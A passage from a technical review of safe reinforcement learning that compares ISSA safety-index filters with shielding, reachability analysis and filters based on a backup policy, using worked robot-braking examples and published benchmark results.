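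| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.352 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.383 | 0 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.206 | 0.267 | 0.240 | 0.354 | 0.344 |

A policy trained behind the filter has no reason to avoid corrections, so it can be unsafe once the filter is removed. Without the filter, TRPO-ISSA had some safety cost in seven of the nine settings, and it did worse than plain TRPO on Ant and Walker. For Point, though, it was much safer than plain TRPO, so training behind the filter had made the policy itself somewhat safer.

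With the filter removed, S-3PO had no cost in four settings and very little in three more. It was worse than TRPO-ISSA for Point with eight hazards, and it failed on Walker. SCPO, a method that limits the largest real cost and uses no filter, had a lower final cost than unfiltered S-3PO for Point with eight hazards, Point with four pillars, and Walker.

The imagined cost also reduced the share of steps on which the filter corrected Point's actions, from 18–35% under TRPO-ISSA to 0.6–3.4% under S-3PO. For Walker, the share stayed at about 3%, so the policy never learned to avoid corrections there.

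Without the filter, however, S-3PO's return was on average 8% lower than plain TRPO's, and 22% lower with eight pillars. With the filter on, TRPO-ISSA's return stayed within about 1% of plain TRPO's in every setting except Swimmer, where it was 4% lower. If an engineer can keep the filter running, training with the imagined cost may therefore sacrifice reward for safety that the filter already provides.

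### Violations with the filter on

Sun and colleagues say S-3PO learns with zero training violations, but their detailed results do not fully support this. For Walker, the cost was clearly above zero with the filter on. For Point with eight pillars, the cost was zero at the end of training but averaged 0.0002 per step over all of training. Each step of contact with a pillar adds 1 to the cost, so this is roughly 1,200 steps of contact in 6 million.

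TRPO-ISSA had violations in five of the six Point settings, although Zhao and colleagues reported none for this kind of robot. The policy's behavior probably matters, because S-3PO used the same filter and ended training with zero safety cost in all six settings. A policy that needs correction in a third of its steps spends much more time near the edge of the safe set, where any flaw in the index or the search can lead to a violation.

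TRPO-ISSA's costs also rose with the number of obstacles, from 0 to 0.015 for hazards and from 0.002 to 0.071 for pillars. This is consistent with the concern about several obstacles being critical at once, though the experiments do not isolate the cause. If all the theorems' assumptions had held, neither policy would have produced violations. The zeros in the journal paper therefore do not show that ISSA prevents every violation for Point under all learning algorithms and layouts.

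### Safe set actor-critic: learning without a simulator

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the safety index in another way. Their safe set actor-critic has no filter and no simulator to query. It takes the form of its index and the design rule from ISSA, and learns how each action changes the index. The quantity it learns is

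q(x, u) = φ(x′) − max{φ(x) − η, 0},

where x′ is the state that follows. An action is safe by ISSA's definition if q is at most zero. A neural network, called a critic, estimates q from recorded steps. Most critics in reinforcement learning predict a sum over the future, but this one predicts only the next step. It needs no equations, just the distance to the obstacle and its rate of change before and after each action.

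Unlike an ordinary cost signal, q lets the robot learn about danger before it hits anything. In the braking example with a negligible η, accelerating at 1 m/s² gives q = 0.071, braking at 1.5 m/s² gives 0.006, and braking at 2 m/s² gives −0.0075. A collision cost would be zero for all three actions if the obstacle were still some distance away.

The method extends the Lagrangian approach to keep the policy within the limit. An ordinary Lagrangian method has a single weight λ for the total cost, so a low cost in some states can offset a high cost in others. Ma and colleagues instead train a second network that gives each state its own weight λ(x). The weight can grow in states where the policy's actions still raise the index too much, without further restricting the policy elsewhere.

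The policy provably converges to the best one that satisfies the constraint, under assumptions that include a safe action in every relevant state. In tests on Safety Gym and on simulated driving with a real vehicle controller in the loop, the converged policies had no violations and performed comparably to a baseline that uses a model of the dynamics. Standard methods with a cost limit of zero kept violating the constraint even after convergence.

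Ma and colleagues claim zero violations only for the converged policy. Early in training, the critic and the weights are unreliable, and no filter stops an unsafe action. Even after convergence, safety depends on a network's estimate of q, which may be wrong in states the robot rarely visited. The method therefore suits tasks where violations are acceptable during training but the robot cannot run a simulator during operation.

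## Comparison with shielding

ISSA runs a simulator each time it checks whether an action is safe, whereas a shield, in the strict sense, looks up an answer computed before training. To produce those answers, an engineer describes the system with a finite number of states, and an algorithm works out which actions are safe in each.

### How a shield is built

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains shield construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

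The first input is a specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For the tank, G(level < 100) forbids an overflow, and

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds. An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks, for example, how long the valve has been closed.

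The second input is an abstraction, a finite model that lists which water levels can follow each combination of water level and valve setting. The model can be coarse, but it must include every transition that is possible in the real tank.

The algorithm combines the specification and the abstraction into a game. In each turn, the environment picks the next observation from those the abstraction allows, and the controller then chooses an action. The controller loses if the specification is ever violated. The winning region contains all game states from which the controller can keep satisfying the specification forever, whatever the environment does, so it is the maximal invariant set of the finite model. To find it, the algorithm starts with all states that currently satisfy the specification and repeatedly removes those where no action is guaranteed to keep the game in the remaining set,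 until there are none left to remove. The shield then allows exactly those actions that are guaranteed to keep the game in the winning region.

The tank's game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 liters.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and prevents every violation, provided the real system behaves as the abstraction allows. The shield also interferes as little as the abstraction permits, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some system that fits the abstraction. ISSA's more conservative safety index does not have this property. However, a shield built from a coarse abstraction still blocks many harmless actions.

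### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe, as ISSA does. Listing the safe actions is easy when there are few actions to check, as with a valve that has two settings. ISSA can only test one action at a time, so it cannot provide such a list.

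The basic post-posed shield replaces every unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues improve on this by having the policy rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty for corrections found the optimal path. Unlike ISSA's distance between actions, a ranking can represent that steering left is a better substitute than braking.

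The policy generally has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. Whether it may open the valve depends on how long ago the valve closed, and without this information the allowed actions would seem to change at random. When the policy observes both states, the usual convergence results apply, as they do with a perfect filter.

In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without affecting the score.

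### The straight-line robot as a grid game

Suppose the straight-line robot chooses every 0.1 seconds between full braking, constant speed and full acceleration. Its speed changes in steps of 0.25 m/s, which gives five possible speeds. The abstraction divides the gap to the obstacle into 0.05 m cells and records only the robot's cell, so it has to use the worst-case position within that cell.

In the first 0.1 seconds of full braking from 1 m/s, the robot travels 0.0875 m, or 1.75 cells. This brings it one or two cells closer, depending on where in a cell it starts, and the game assumes the worst case of two. The next three steps cover 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 cells, which count as 2, 1 and 1 in the worst case. Stopping therefore takes 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 cells, so the shield requires a gap of 0.3 m.

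The algorithm finds this number without a formula for the stopping distance. At top speed, the first pass deletes all gaps below 0.1 m, where even full braking might end in a collision within one step. The second pass raises the limit to 0.2 m, the third to 0.25 m and the fourth to 0.3 m, and later passes don't change it.

The table compares the required gaps. The continuous-time index uses k = 0.5 and σ near zero. The discrete-time index follows the rule for steps of 0.1 seconds, with k = 0.44 and σ just above 0.1 m.

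| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Shield (m) | Continuous-time index (m) | Discrete-time index (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.1125 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the shield also acts only every 0.1 seconds. The shield is less conservative at every speed because the game calculates the braking step by step, while the index rule uses only the top speed and the strongest braking.

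The shield's extra distance comes entirely from rounding. With cells of 0.1 m it would require 0.4 m at top speed, and with cells of 0.025 m it would require 0.25 m. With cells of 0.0125 m, each braking step covers a whole number of cells, so the shield would require exactly the stopping distance.

The game can also include an obstacle that moves unpredictably, such as a person who may walk towards the robot at up to 0.5 m/s and change speed at any time. If the robot cannot reverse, the winning region is empty, because a person who keeps walking will eventually reach the robot. If the robot can reverse at 0.5 m/s and has unlimited room behind it, the shield requires a distance of 0.6 m at top speed, while the true minimum is 0.45 m.

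For a closing speed of 1.5 m/s, ISSA's continuous-time rule gives k = 0.6. Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s towards someone standing 0.6 m away, so φ = 0. If the person suddenly starts walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, φ jumps to 0.3 and the robot is outside the invariant safe set. This can happen because the safety index φ assumes bounded accelerations, whereas shielding's safety game already accounts for every change of speed.

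### Probabilistic shields

An ordinary shield needs at least one action that rules out a violation altogether. In a crowded warehouse there may be none. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a finite model with probabilities. For each action a, they compute p(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the robot can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows the action if

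δ·p(a) ≤ p_min,

where p_min is the lowest p(a) in that state and δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.5, the robot may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. If the safest action carries no risk, any positive δ leaves only risk-free actions.

This rule limits the risk of each action relative to the safest alternative, but not the total risk. Suppose that at every step, the safest action has a 0.1% chance of an immediate crash and another has a 1% chance, and that the shield looks ten steps ahead. Then p is about 1% for the safest action and 1.9% for the other, because the calculation assumes the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. A robot that always takes the riskier action has a 63% chance of crashing within 100 steps, compared with 10% for one that always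 takes the safest action.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They mention a stricter shield that assumes the worst later choices and enforces an absolute limit, but this shield could leave the robot with no allowed action.

They tested their shield on Pac-Man, with a horizon of 10 steps and ghost behavior learned from observation. During training, it raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost, but only from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts the player never won, because a 10-step horizon is too short to avoid being surrounded. These shields make learning much safer but do not enforce a hard constraint.

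### Shields built from a simulator

Few robots come with a finite abstraction. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) build one by simulation. They need a program that can start in any chosen state and carry out any chosen action, which is very close to what ISSA needs. They divide the state space into a grid. For each cell and action, they simulate one control step from a few evenly spaced starting points and record which cells the system reaches. They then solve the game on these cells as before.

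In the main example, a player must keep a ball bouncing and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. The computation took 19 minutes on a grid of 3.6 million cells, with 16 starting points per cell. An established verification tool, which calculates a guaranteed bound on where the ball can go, took 41 hours on the same grid.

Even with a perfect simulator, the shield is not guaranteed to be safe, because simulation can miss a cell that the system reaches only from an untested starting point. Testing found an unsafe run with a coarser grid and 4 starting points per cell instead of 16. With 16 starting points and the finer grid, a million episodes of random actions produced no violations, so the risk is below about 5 in a million per episode, with 99% confidence.

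Results for a voltage converter show that sparse sampling can be misleading. On the coarsest grid, the shield with two starting points per dimension passed all its tests. With three or four, the algorithm found more possible transitions and classified even the initial state as unsafe. The first shield existed only because the simulation had missed those transitions. A finer grid solved the problem.

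*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the method and compresses the finished shield by merging neighboring cells with the same safe actions. For the ball, this reduced 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions, making the shield small enough to be practical on a robot's own computer. According to the paper, a coarser grid makes the ball's shield more restrictive or leaves no safe cells at all.

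A better choice of variables can avoid this. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity, 1,300 cells were enough and the computation took 5 seconds. Similarly, if the grid for the straight-line robot uses the margin m (the gap minus the stopping distance) instead of the gap, full braking never changes the cell. The shield then requires exactly the stopping distance, however coarse the cells are. But finding such a variable requires knowledge of the physics.

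### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Shield from a finite model | Grid shield from a simulator | ISSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Abstraction that covers all real behavior | Simulator, finite list of actions | Simulator, bounds on speed, acceleration and turning |
| Can enforce | Any safety rule in temporal logic | A set of forbidden states | One state constraint, φ0(x) ≤ 0 |
| Main computation | Before training | Before training | At each correction |
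| Main obstacle to scaling | Number of state variables, length of the formula | Number of state variables | Number of action components |
| Guarantee covers | Every system within the abstraction | Tested behavior, statistically | The exact model, if the assumptions hold |

Temporal logic can express rules about the past. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the robot may cross a bomb but not stay on it for more than two consecutive steps. ISSA could represent this rule only if the engineer added a timer to the state. ISSA's published design rule covers only distances to obstacles, so the engineer would also need a new safety index and a new proof.

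Scaling is the strongest argument for ISSA. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each of the twelve actions of Doggo, a four-legged robot, drives one joint, ten values per joint angle give a trillion cells, without counting speeds. ISSA never lists the states, and its search stays manageable as long as safe actions are common, as they were in the tests with Doggo.

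A shield does not have to model the whole robot, however. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that its size depends only on what matters for safety. Their Seaquest policy received full images of the screen, but the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it carried. A shield for Doggo could similarly use only distance and speed, but the engineer would then have to supply a controller that translates "brake" into twelve joint commands and is certain to work, whereas ISSA searches for those commands itself.

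A finished shield responds almost instantly, while ISSA's search took 0.076 seconds for the wheeled robot Point. The total amount of simulation can be similar. The bouncing-ball shield required about 115 million simulated steps to compute and none afterward, and the same number of steps would cover roughly 1.3 million ISSA corrections at 90 steps each. If the obstacles move, a shield computed for a fixed map must be recomputed, whereas ISSA queries the simulator with the new positions. Computing the shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took about six hours on a single processor.

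Shielding and ISSA both offer guarantees that depend on a model, but an engineer can make shielding's abstraction safer by allowing more outcomes. If the floor may slope, the abstraction can include several outcomes for the same braking command, and the resulting shield will cover all of them. ISSA's function f returns a single next state, so the engineer has to add a separate error margin. However, an abstraction that omits a possible outcome is no better than a wrong simulator, because in the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins automatically once the system does something the abstraction rules out, and the shield's guarantee no longer holds from then on.

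### Replacing, projecting or masking actions

The choice of substitute action affects learning, regardless of how safe actions are identified. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three approaches. Replacement substitutes a safe action, either chosen at random or a fixed fallback. Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, as ISSA tries to do. Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions, as a preemptive shield does.

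In the earlier search example, the policy proposes +1 m/s² and the safe accelerations run from −2.5 to −1.8. Projection gives −1.8, full braking as a fallback gives −2.5, and random replacement gives −2.15 on average.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated drone that had to hover at a point, using five versions of common learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three approaches used the same precomputed safe set. None violated the safety constraints, while the unfiltered algorithms still did after convergence. On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions had the highest average reward and intervened least often. A constant penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection, raising them above the average of the unfiltered algorithms.

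Projection did worst in practice, and Krasowski and colleagues advise against it unless a suitable barrier function or predictive controller already exists. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimizer without a solution. Projected actions also lie on the edge of the safe set, which often left few safe actions at the next step.

The first problem hardly affects ISSA, which returns an action it has already tested. The second problem does affect it, because ISSA also looks for actions on the edge of the set of safe actions. But in both benchmark tasks the goal lies well inside the safe set, so a stronger correction also moves the system towards its goal. A robot driving between hazards may instead lose time with every unnecessary correction. The benchmark therefore gives a good reason to test ISSA with random or stronger safe actions, but it does not show that they would work better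 for such a robot.

Masking is simple with a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's output to a smaller box with the same center as the full range. This would not help the robot moving in a straight line near an obstacle, because all its safe accelerations are at the braking end of the range.

In the benchmark, having the learner record the executed action instead of the proposed one made training worse with replacement, especially for PPO. It helped with projection, perhaps because the executed action is closer to what the policy might have chosen.

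A shield can be applied during training or added only afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two approaches on a cruise controller that had to follow another car as closely as possible, and the controller trained with the shield had 39% lower costs. A policy trained without a shield may rely on unsafe actions, which the shield then often has to override.

### Shields for unknown dynamics

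Recent work tries to build shields without a model supplied in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a family of finite models from samples and builds a shield that admits exactly the policies that are safe for every model in the family. With high confidence, the shield is safe for the true system both during and after training, and it becomes less restrictive as more data arrive. Unlike the Pac-Man shield, it enforces an absolute limit on the probability of a violation.

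*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents a shielding method for continuous systems that learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, as uncertainty-aware ISSA does. When a proposed action is too risky, a safe controller computed in advance takes over, so the method does not need to search for the nearest safe action. It guarantees safety with a probability that the engineer can choose.

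*RECREG* (2026) learns the fallback controller too, and handles any safety rule that a finite automaton can monitor. One version estimates the risk of each action directly from experience, without a model. A proof shows that this estimate converges, but convergence alone does not prevent violations while the estimate is still poor.

### No direct test

No published study appears to test ISSA against a shield built from a finite model. Zhao and colleagues discuss "shield synthesis–style approaches" in their journal paper, but they use the term for any layer that corrects actions. Their experiments include one such method, the linear safety layer, which uses no finite model, temporal specification or game. Its poor results are therefore not evidence about shields in the strict sense. The overview table in the 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues compares 18 methods, none of them a synthesized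 shield, and the tables of earlier work in Krasowski and colleagues' survey do not include ISSA.

Such a test would be feasible for Point with a single obstacle. A grid over distance, direction and speed is small enough to compute, and both methods could query the same simulator. The test would measure how much the index's extra caution reduces reward.

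## Comparison with reachability-based and backup-policy filters

ISSA's safety index is a formula with a few constants, and it excludes many states from which the robot could still avoid a collision. Reachability analysis computes the largest set in which the robot can stay safe, and a backup policy defines a safe set through simulated escape maneuvers. Both can leave the learned policy more freedom than ISSA does. But reachability analysis becomes impractical for robots with many state variables, and the quality of the backup policy limits how much freedom a backup-policy filter can allow.

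### The worst future margin

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from a margin ℓ(x) = −φ0(x), which is positive in acceptable states. For the straight-line robot, ℓ is the gap g. The method gives every state x a value V(x), the smallest margin the robot will have from x onward if it acts as safely as it can. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the robot can avoid failure exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. The states that satisfy this condition therefore form the maximal invariant set.

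In discrete time, V solves the equation

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u))}.

The worst margin either occurs now or comes later and depends on the action u. To solve the equation, a computer starts with V = ℓ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. Each pass adds one more step of full braking. For the straight-line robot at 1 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, V falls from g to g − 0.0875, then to g − 0.15, g − 0.1875 and finally g − 0.2. In general, V = g − v²/5, the margin m from the braking filter.

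The continuous-time version also allows for a disturbance d, such as wind. If the robot moves according to ẋ = F(x, u, d), the equation is

0 = min{ℓ(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x)·F(x, u, d)}.

The disturbance always takes the value that is worst for the robot. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes V as the unique "viscosity solution" of this equation, a type of solution that may have kinks where ∇V does not exist.

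Without disturbances, the straight-line robot's V satisfies this equation, because full braking keeps a moving robot's margin constant and every weaker action lowers it.

*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) points out that V yields a family of invariant sets, one for each safety margin. For example, the straight-line robot can also stay forever in the set where V ≥ 0.05, which gives it 5 cm to spare at every speed.

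### A filter that acts only at the boundary

While V is positive, the robot may take any action. When V reaches zero, the filter imposes the safest action, which for the straight-line robot is full braking. A filter that acts in discrete steps must check that V(f(x, u)) ≥ 0 before it approves an action.

A reachability-based filter applies the same test as ISSA, but with −V in place of the safety index φ, where V is the reachability value function. −V is a perfect safety index because every state in the maximal invariant set has at least one action that passes the test. Reachability analysis computes this index from the dynamics, whereas ISSA starts from an index of fixed form and adjusts its constants.

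*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) applies a reachability-based filter to a learning robot. The method needs only an approximate model of the robot. It treats everything the model leaves out as a disturbance and uses a Gaussian process to estimate from data how large that disturbance can be in each state. The filter intervenes at the boundary of the computed safe set, and also when new observations suggest the estimated bounds may be wrong.

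A real quadrotor using the method learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without ever crashing, even though the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. When the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not account for, the quadrotor moved away from the disturbed region. Without the check on the disturbance bounds, the fan could drive it into the ground, even under a safety policy designed for worst-case disturbances. ISSA has no comparable test on hardware.

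Reachability analysis also requires a smaller gap than a tightened safety index to handle a worst-case disturbance. If the straight-line robot's acceleration can differ from the model's by up to 0.5, 1 or 2 m/s², the maximal invariant set requires gaps of 0.25, 0.33 and 1 m at top speed, while the tightened ISSA rule required 0.62, 0.81 and 2.36 m. Reachability analysis also handles the perpendicular position in which no k was large enough. A robot that can hold its position away from the obstacle has a positive V, so the filter accepts standing still.

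Zhao and colleagues object that the framework relies heavily on an explicit analytical model. This is true of the continuous-time equation, but the discrete-time equation requires only f(x, u), which a simulator can supply. However, a computer can store V only at selected states and must interpolate between them, so a solution built from simulator queries has the same weakness as a grid shield built by simulation.

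### Why grids fail and what learning gives up

The standard method computes V on a grid over the state space. With 100 values per variable, the straight-line robot's two variables need 10,000 grid points. A planar robot near one moving obstacle has about six variables (relative position, heading, speed and the obstacle's velocity), so its grid needs a trillion points, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. A quadrotor with ten state variables would need 10²⁰ points. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) contrasts this exponential growth in computation with barrier functions, which take less computation to obtain but usually cover only part of the maximal set.

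Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both reachability analysis and Gaussian processes scale poorly, and they used only low-dimensional examples. They note that some larger systems split into loosely connected parts that can be analyzed separately.

A neural network can approximate V without a grid. One common approach learns a value for each state and action,

Q(x, u) = min{ℓ(x), max_u′ Q(f(x, u), u′)},

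so that the filter can judge a proposed action without predicting the next state. *Safety with Agency* (2025) builds a filter for human racing drivers on an equation of this kind.

Using the network loses the guarantee, because nothing limits its error in states that training covered poorly. If the learned V is 5 cm too high when the straight-line robot approaches at top speed, the filter starts braking only when the gap is 0.15 m, and the robot hits the obstacle at 0.5 m/s under full braking.

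Verification can restore some of the safety guarantees lost when a filter is learned. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) state two conditions under which a learned Q is provably safe, and design their networks so that a computer can check these conditions. Changliu Liu, who helped develop ISSA, is a co-author. The filter needs no model while the robot runs, so unlike ISSA, it doesn't depend on a fast simulator.

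### Which safe states the index gives up

For the straight-line robot, the maximal invariant set requires a gap of v²/5. ISSA's continuous-time index with σ near zero requires k·v.

| Speed (m/s) | Maximal invariant set (m) | Index with k = 0.4 (m) | Index with k = 0.5 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With k = 0.4, the index requires eight times the necessary gap at a quarter of top speed. The safe states it excludes are mostly slow ones close to the obstacle, which matter for tasks such as docking or passing through a doorway. On a chart of gap against speed, the index keeps 60% of the safe area within 0.4 m of the obstacle when k = 0.4 and 48% when k = 0.5.

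The cause is the linear speed term. To stay on the boundary of the index, where g = k·v, the robot must brake at v/k. With k = 0.4, that is 2.5 m/s² at top speed but only 0.625 m/s² at 0.25 m/s. Stopping distance under constant braking grows with the square of the speed, so a robot following the boundary g = v²/5 brakes at 2.5 m/s² all the way. A single k large enough for top speed is therefore too large for every lower speed.

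The general form of the safety index allows a different distance term φ0*, which would avoid most of this loss. Choosing φ0* = −√(5g) and k1 = 1 gives φ = v − √(5g), and φ ≤ 0 is then exactly the maximal invariant set. However, only one acceleration is safe on the boundary, and a search can miss it. Replacing 5 with 4.8 makes accelerations from −2.5 to −2.4 m/s² safe there and raises the required gap at top speed only from 0.2 to 0.21 m. For a robot that also turns, this index would need a new proof. Its slope also becomes very steep near the obstacle, so small errors in the measured gap would matter most there.

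### Checking a whole plan

Other filters avoid computing a set for the entire state space and instead check, while the robot runs, whether a particular plan is safe.

In Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS) (Shao, Chen, Kousik and Vasudevan, 2021), the policy chooses the parameters of a short trajectory instead of a motor command. According to the 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues, RTS computes in advance the reachable set, which is everywhere the robot could go while tracking each kind of trajectory. During operation, it lets the robot follow only plans whose reachable set is safe. Computing this set exactly requires the equations of motion.

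Suppose each plan is to drive at speed p for 0.2 seconds and then brake fully, and the robot can stray up to 0.02 m from its plan. If we ignore the time needed to reach speed p, the robot travels at most 0.2p + p²/5 + 0.02 meters. With a gap of 0.4 m, the filter rejects p = 1, which needs 0.42 m, and accepts p = 0.9, which needs about 0.36 m. The check accounts for tracking errors and motion between control steps, but it limits the policy to motions in the family of plans.

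A filter can also use reachable sets to correct individual actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (2022) does this with polynomial zonotopes, which compactly represent sets with curved edges. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) extends reachability-based filtering to robots with black-box models, which ISSA also handles.

A predictive safety filter searches for its own plan. It looks for actions u_0, …, u_(N−1) that

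minimize |u_0 − u_nom|²
subject to φ0(x_i) ≤ 0 at every step, with x_N in a terminal safe set.

The robot carries out u_0, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step. The terminal safe set is a small set of states in which a known controller can keep the robot forever. For the straight-line robot, this set can be the states where it is standing still outside the obstacle.

The five-step emergency-braking controller of Yang and colleagues lacked this terminal condition. With five steps of 0.1 seconds, a predictive filter for the straight-line robot can plan one free action followed by four steps of full braking, so it allows top speed. With three steps, the robot must be able to stop within the two steps after the first action, so the filter never lets it exceed 0.5 m/s, even in an empty hall. A short horizon therefore makes this filter too cautious rather than unsafe.

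### Sets defined by a backup policy

A backup-policy filter replaces the search for a plan with a fixed fallback controller. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters and gives a common definition of the safe set they use. A state belongs to the set if switching to the backup policy immediately would avoid all violations and bring the robot into a terminal safe set within a fixed time.

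Kim and colleagues call the safe set of one of these filters an "implicit safe set". They use "implicit" to describe the set, which has no formula and which the filter can test only by simulation. In ISSA's name, the word refers to the dynamics.

Full braking as the backup policy recovers the exact set for the straight-line robot. From gap g and speed v, the simulated robot stops after v²/5 meters, so the maneuver succeeds if and only if g ≥ v²/5. The simulation has to cover the 0.4 seconds needed to stop from top speed. Nobody has to derive the formula, because the simulation computes the stopping distance. A backup policy that brakes at only 1.25 m/s² would give a smaller set, with a required gap of 0.4 m at top speed.

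Model predictive shielding (MPS) is the simplest of the three filters. It simulates one step of the nominal action followed by the backup policy, and allows the action if the whole path is safe. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup policy. With 0.1-second steps, a straight-line robot whose nominal action is to continue at 1 m/s may do so until the gap falls below 0.3 m.

MPS brakes harder than necessary. At a gap of 0.25 m, it brakes at 2.5 m/s², although about 1.2 m/s² would keep the robot in the safe set. ISSA's line search could find the milder action if it tested each candidate by simulating the braking maneuver instead of evaluating φ, but each query would then take five simulated steps instead of one.

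MPS can also override a policy that would have stayed safe. If a robot is steering around a pillar, braking from its next state might carry it into the pillar, although completing the turn would not. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The gatekeeper filter reduces it by checking several possible moments for switching to the backup policy and choosing the latest one that keeps the robot safe. In this example, the robot could switch after passing the pillar. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the nominal action unchanged in every state where MPS does.

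The third filter, the backup control barrier function, simulates the backup policy but never switches control to it. It calculates how each possible action would change the margins along the simulated backup path, then picks the action closest to the nominal one that keeps those margins from shrinking too fast. This calculation needs derivatives of the dynamics, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

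For a robot that can turn, braking no longer recovers the maximal set. If the planar robot drives at 1 m/s straight towards an obstacle with d_min = 0.15 m, turning at 4 rad/s takes it around a circle of radius 0.25 m. This turn clears the obstacle from a gap of 0.16 m, while braking needs 0.2 m. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore combines several backup policies and counts a state as safe if any of them works. It also trains a neural network as an additional backup policy, without safety violations during training.

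### Learning the backup policy: PS2-RL

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines a learned backup policy with a backup control barrier function. The method, PS2-RL, needs a deterministic control-affine model of the robot and a state in which the robot can remain, such as hovering. An engineer constructs a small base set around that state, along with a simple controller that provably keeps the robot inside the set.

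In the first phase, reinforcement learning trains a policy to reach the base set quickly and safely. A run that reaches the set after N steps receives a reward of β^N, with β slightly below 1, and a run that fails receives zero. Training runs can enter forbidden states, so this phase should be done in simulation.

The safety proof does not depend on how well this training went, although better training enlarges the safe set. If the learned policy fails from some state, the simulated path shows the failure, and that state is not part of the set.

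In the second phase, the task policy learns with a layer that replaces each action with the nearest one the barrier conditions allow. The theorem guarantees safety for any task policy if the robot starts in the set that the backup policy defines. Guaranteeing safety between control steps also requires smooth dynamics and a sufficiently fast control rate.

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks with target paths designed to leave the safe area. A wheeled vehicle had to follow a curve that swings 2.5 m to each side without straying more than 1.8 m from the center of its lane. A quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a loop 3.5 m high under a 3 m ceiling. The table shows the tracking error and the share of safe episodes from ten training runs of each method, with 1,000 test episodes each. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and CBF-RL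 filters actions with a control barrier function.

| Method | Lane: lateral error (m) | Lane: safe | Loop: position error (m) | Loop: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| SAC with a high penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| MPS with learned recovery | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
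| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

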